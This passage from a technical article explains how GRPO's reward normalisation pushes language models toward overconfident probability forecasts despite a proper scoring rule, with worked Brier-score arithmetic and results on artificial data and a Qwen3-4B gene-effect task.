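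Yax and colleagues studied fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so it is still unclear how far their results extend. A model that writes out its reasoning or searches for evidence might detect a mistake that a quick readout of its activations would miss. Until someone tests this, a developer should measure calibration on subjects far from the training data and separately count the errors that the model repeats every time.

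### An overconfident model from a proper reward

Even with a proper reward and correct labels, the training algorithm can change what the reward encourages. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this with GRPO in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and traced it to the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts of it, 70% and 90%, scored against the same outcome. GRPO's division turns the better score into +1 and the worse one into −1, whatever the gap between them. The table shows how much better the 90% forecast scores than the 70% forecast.

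| Quantity | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| After GRPO's division | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

When an event happens 70% of the time, an honest forecast of 70% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 90%, because the 90% forecast loses four times as much when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens. The division removes that difference in size and keeps only which forecast was closer to the outcome. The 90% forecast is closer whenever the event happens, so it usually scores better. By the same reasoning, 99% beats 90%, so forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate that the absolute gap creates.

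In larger groups the effect is weaker at first but self-reinforcing. Bereket and Leskovec show that when most of the forecasts in a group are above 50%, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in those cases. The forecasts then rise, which increases the imbalance and pushes them higher in the next round.

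They tested this first on artificial data with 20 categories of question, each with its own random probability, using a minimal model that chose a forecast between 1% and 99%. Trained with GRPO and the log score, the model stated 1% for every category below one half and 99% for every category above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments. Each entry in the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

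| Algorithm | Artificial data | Gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75%, 0.239, 0.75 | 67%, 0.292, 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 75%, 0.002, 0.82 | 68%, 0.036, 0.72 |
| PPO | 75%, 0.005, 0.82 | 67%, 0.038, 0.72 |

Accuracy is almost the same in every row, so a developer who watched only accuracy and trusted the proof that the scoring rule is proper would not see the damage. Removing the division repaired the damage with no drawback. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, but their calculations show the same bias for the Brier score, and they expect it for strictly proper rules in general.

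The risk for long answers probably depends on what varies within a group of responses. It should be greatest when a model assigns confidence to a fixed text, because every response is judged on the same claims and verdicts. When each response contains its own claims, a group will include both right and wrong ones, and the division separates good outcomes from bad ones less neatly. That may be why LoVeC's online version, which also used GRPO, had a low calibration error.
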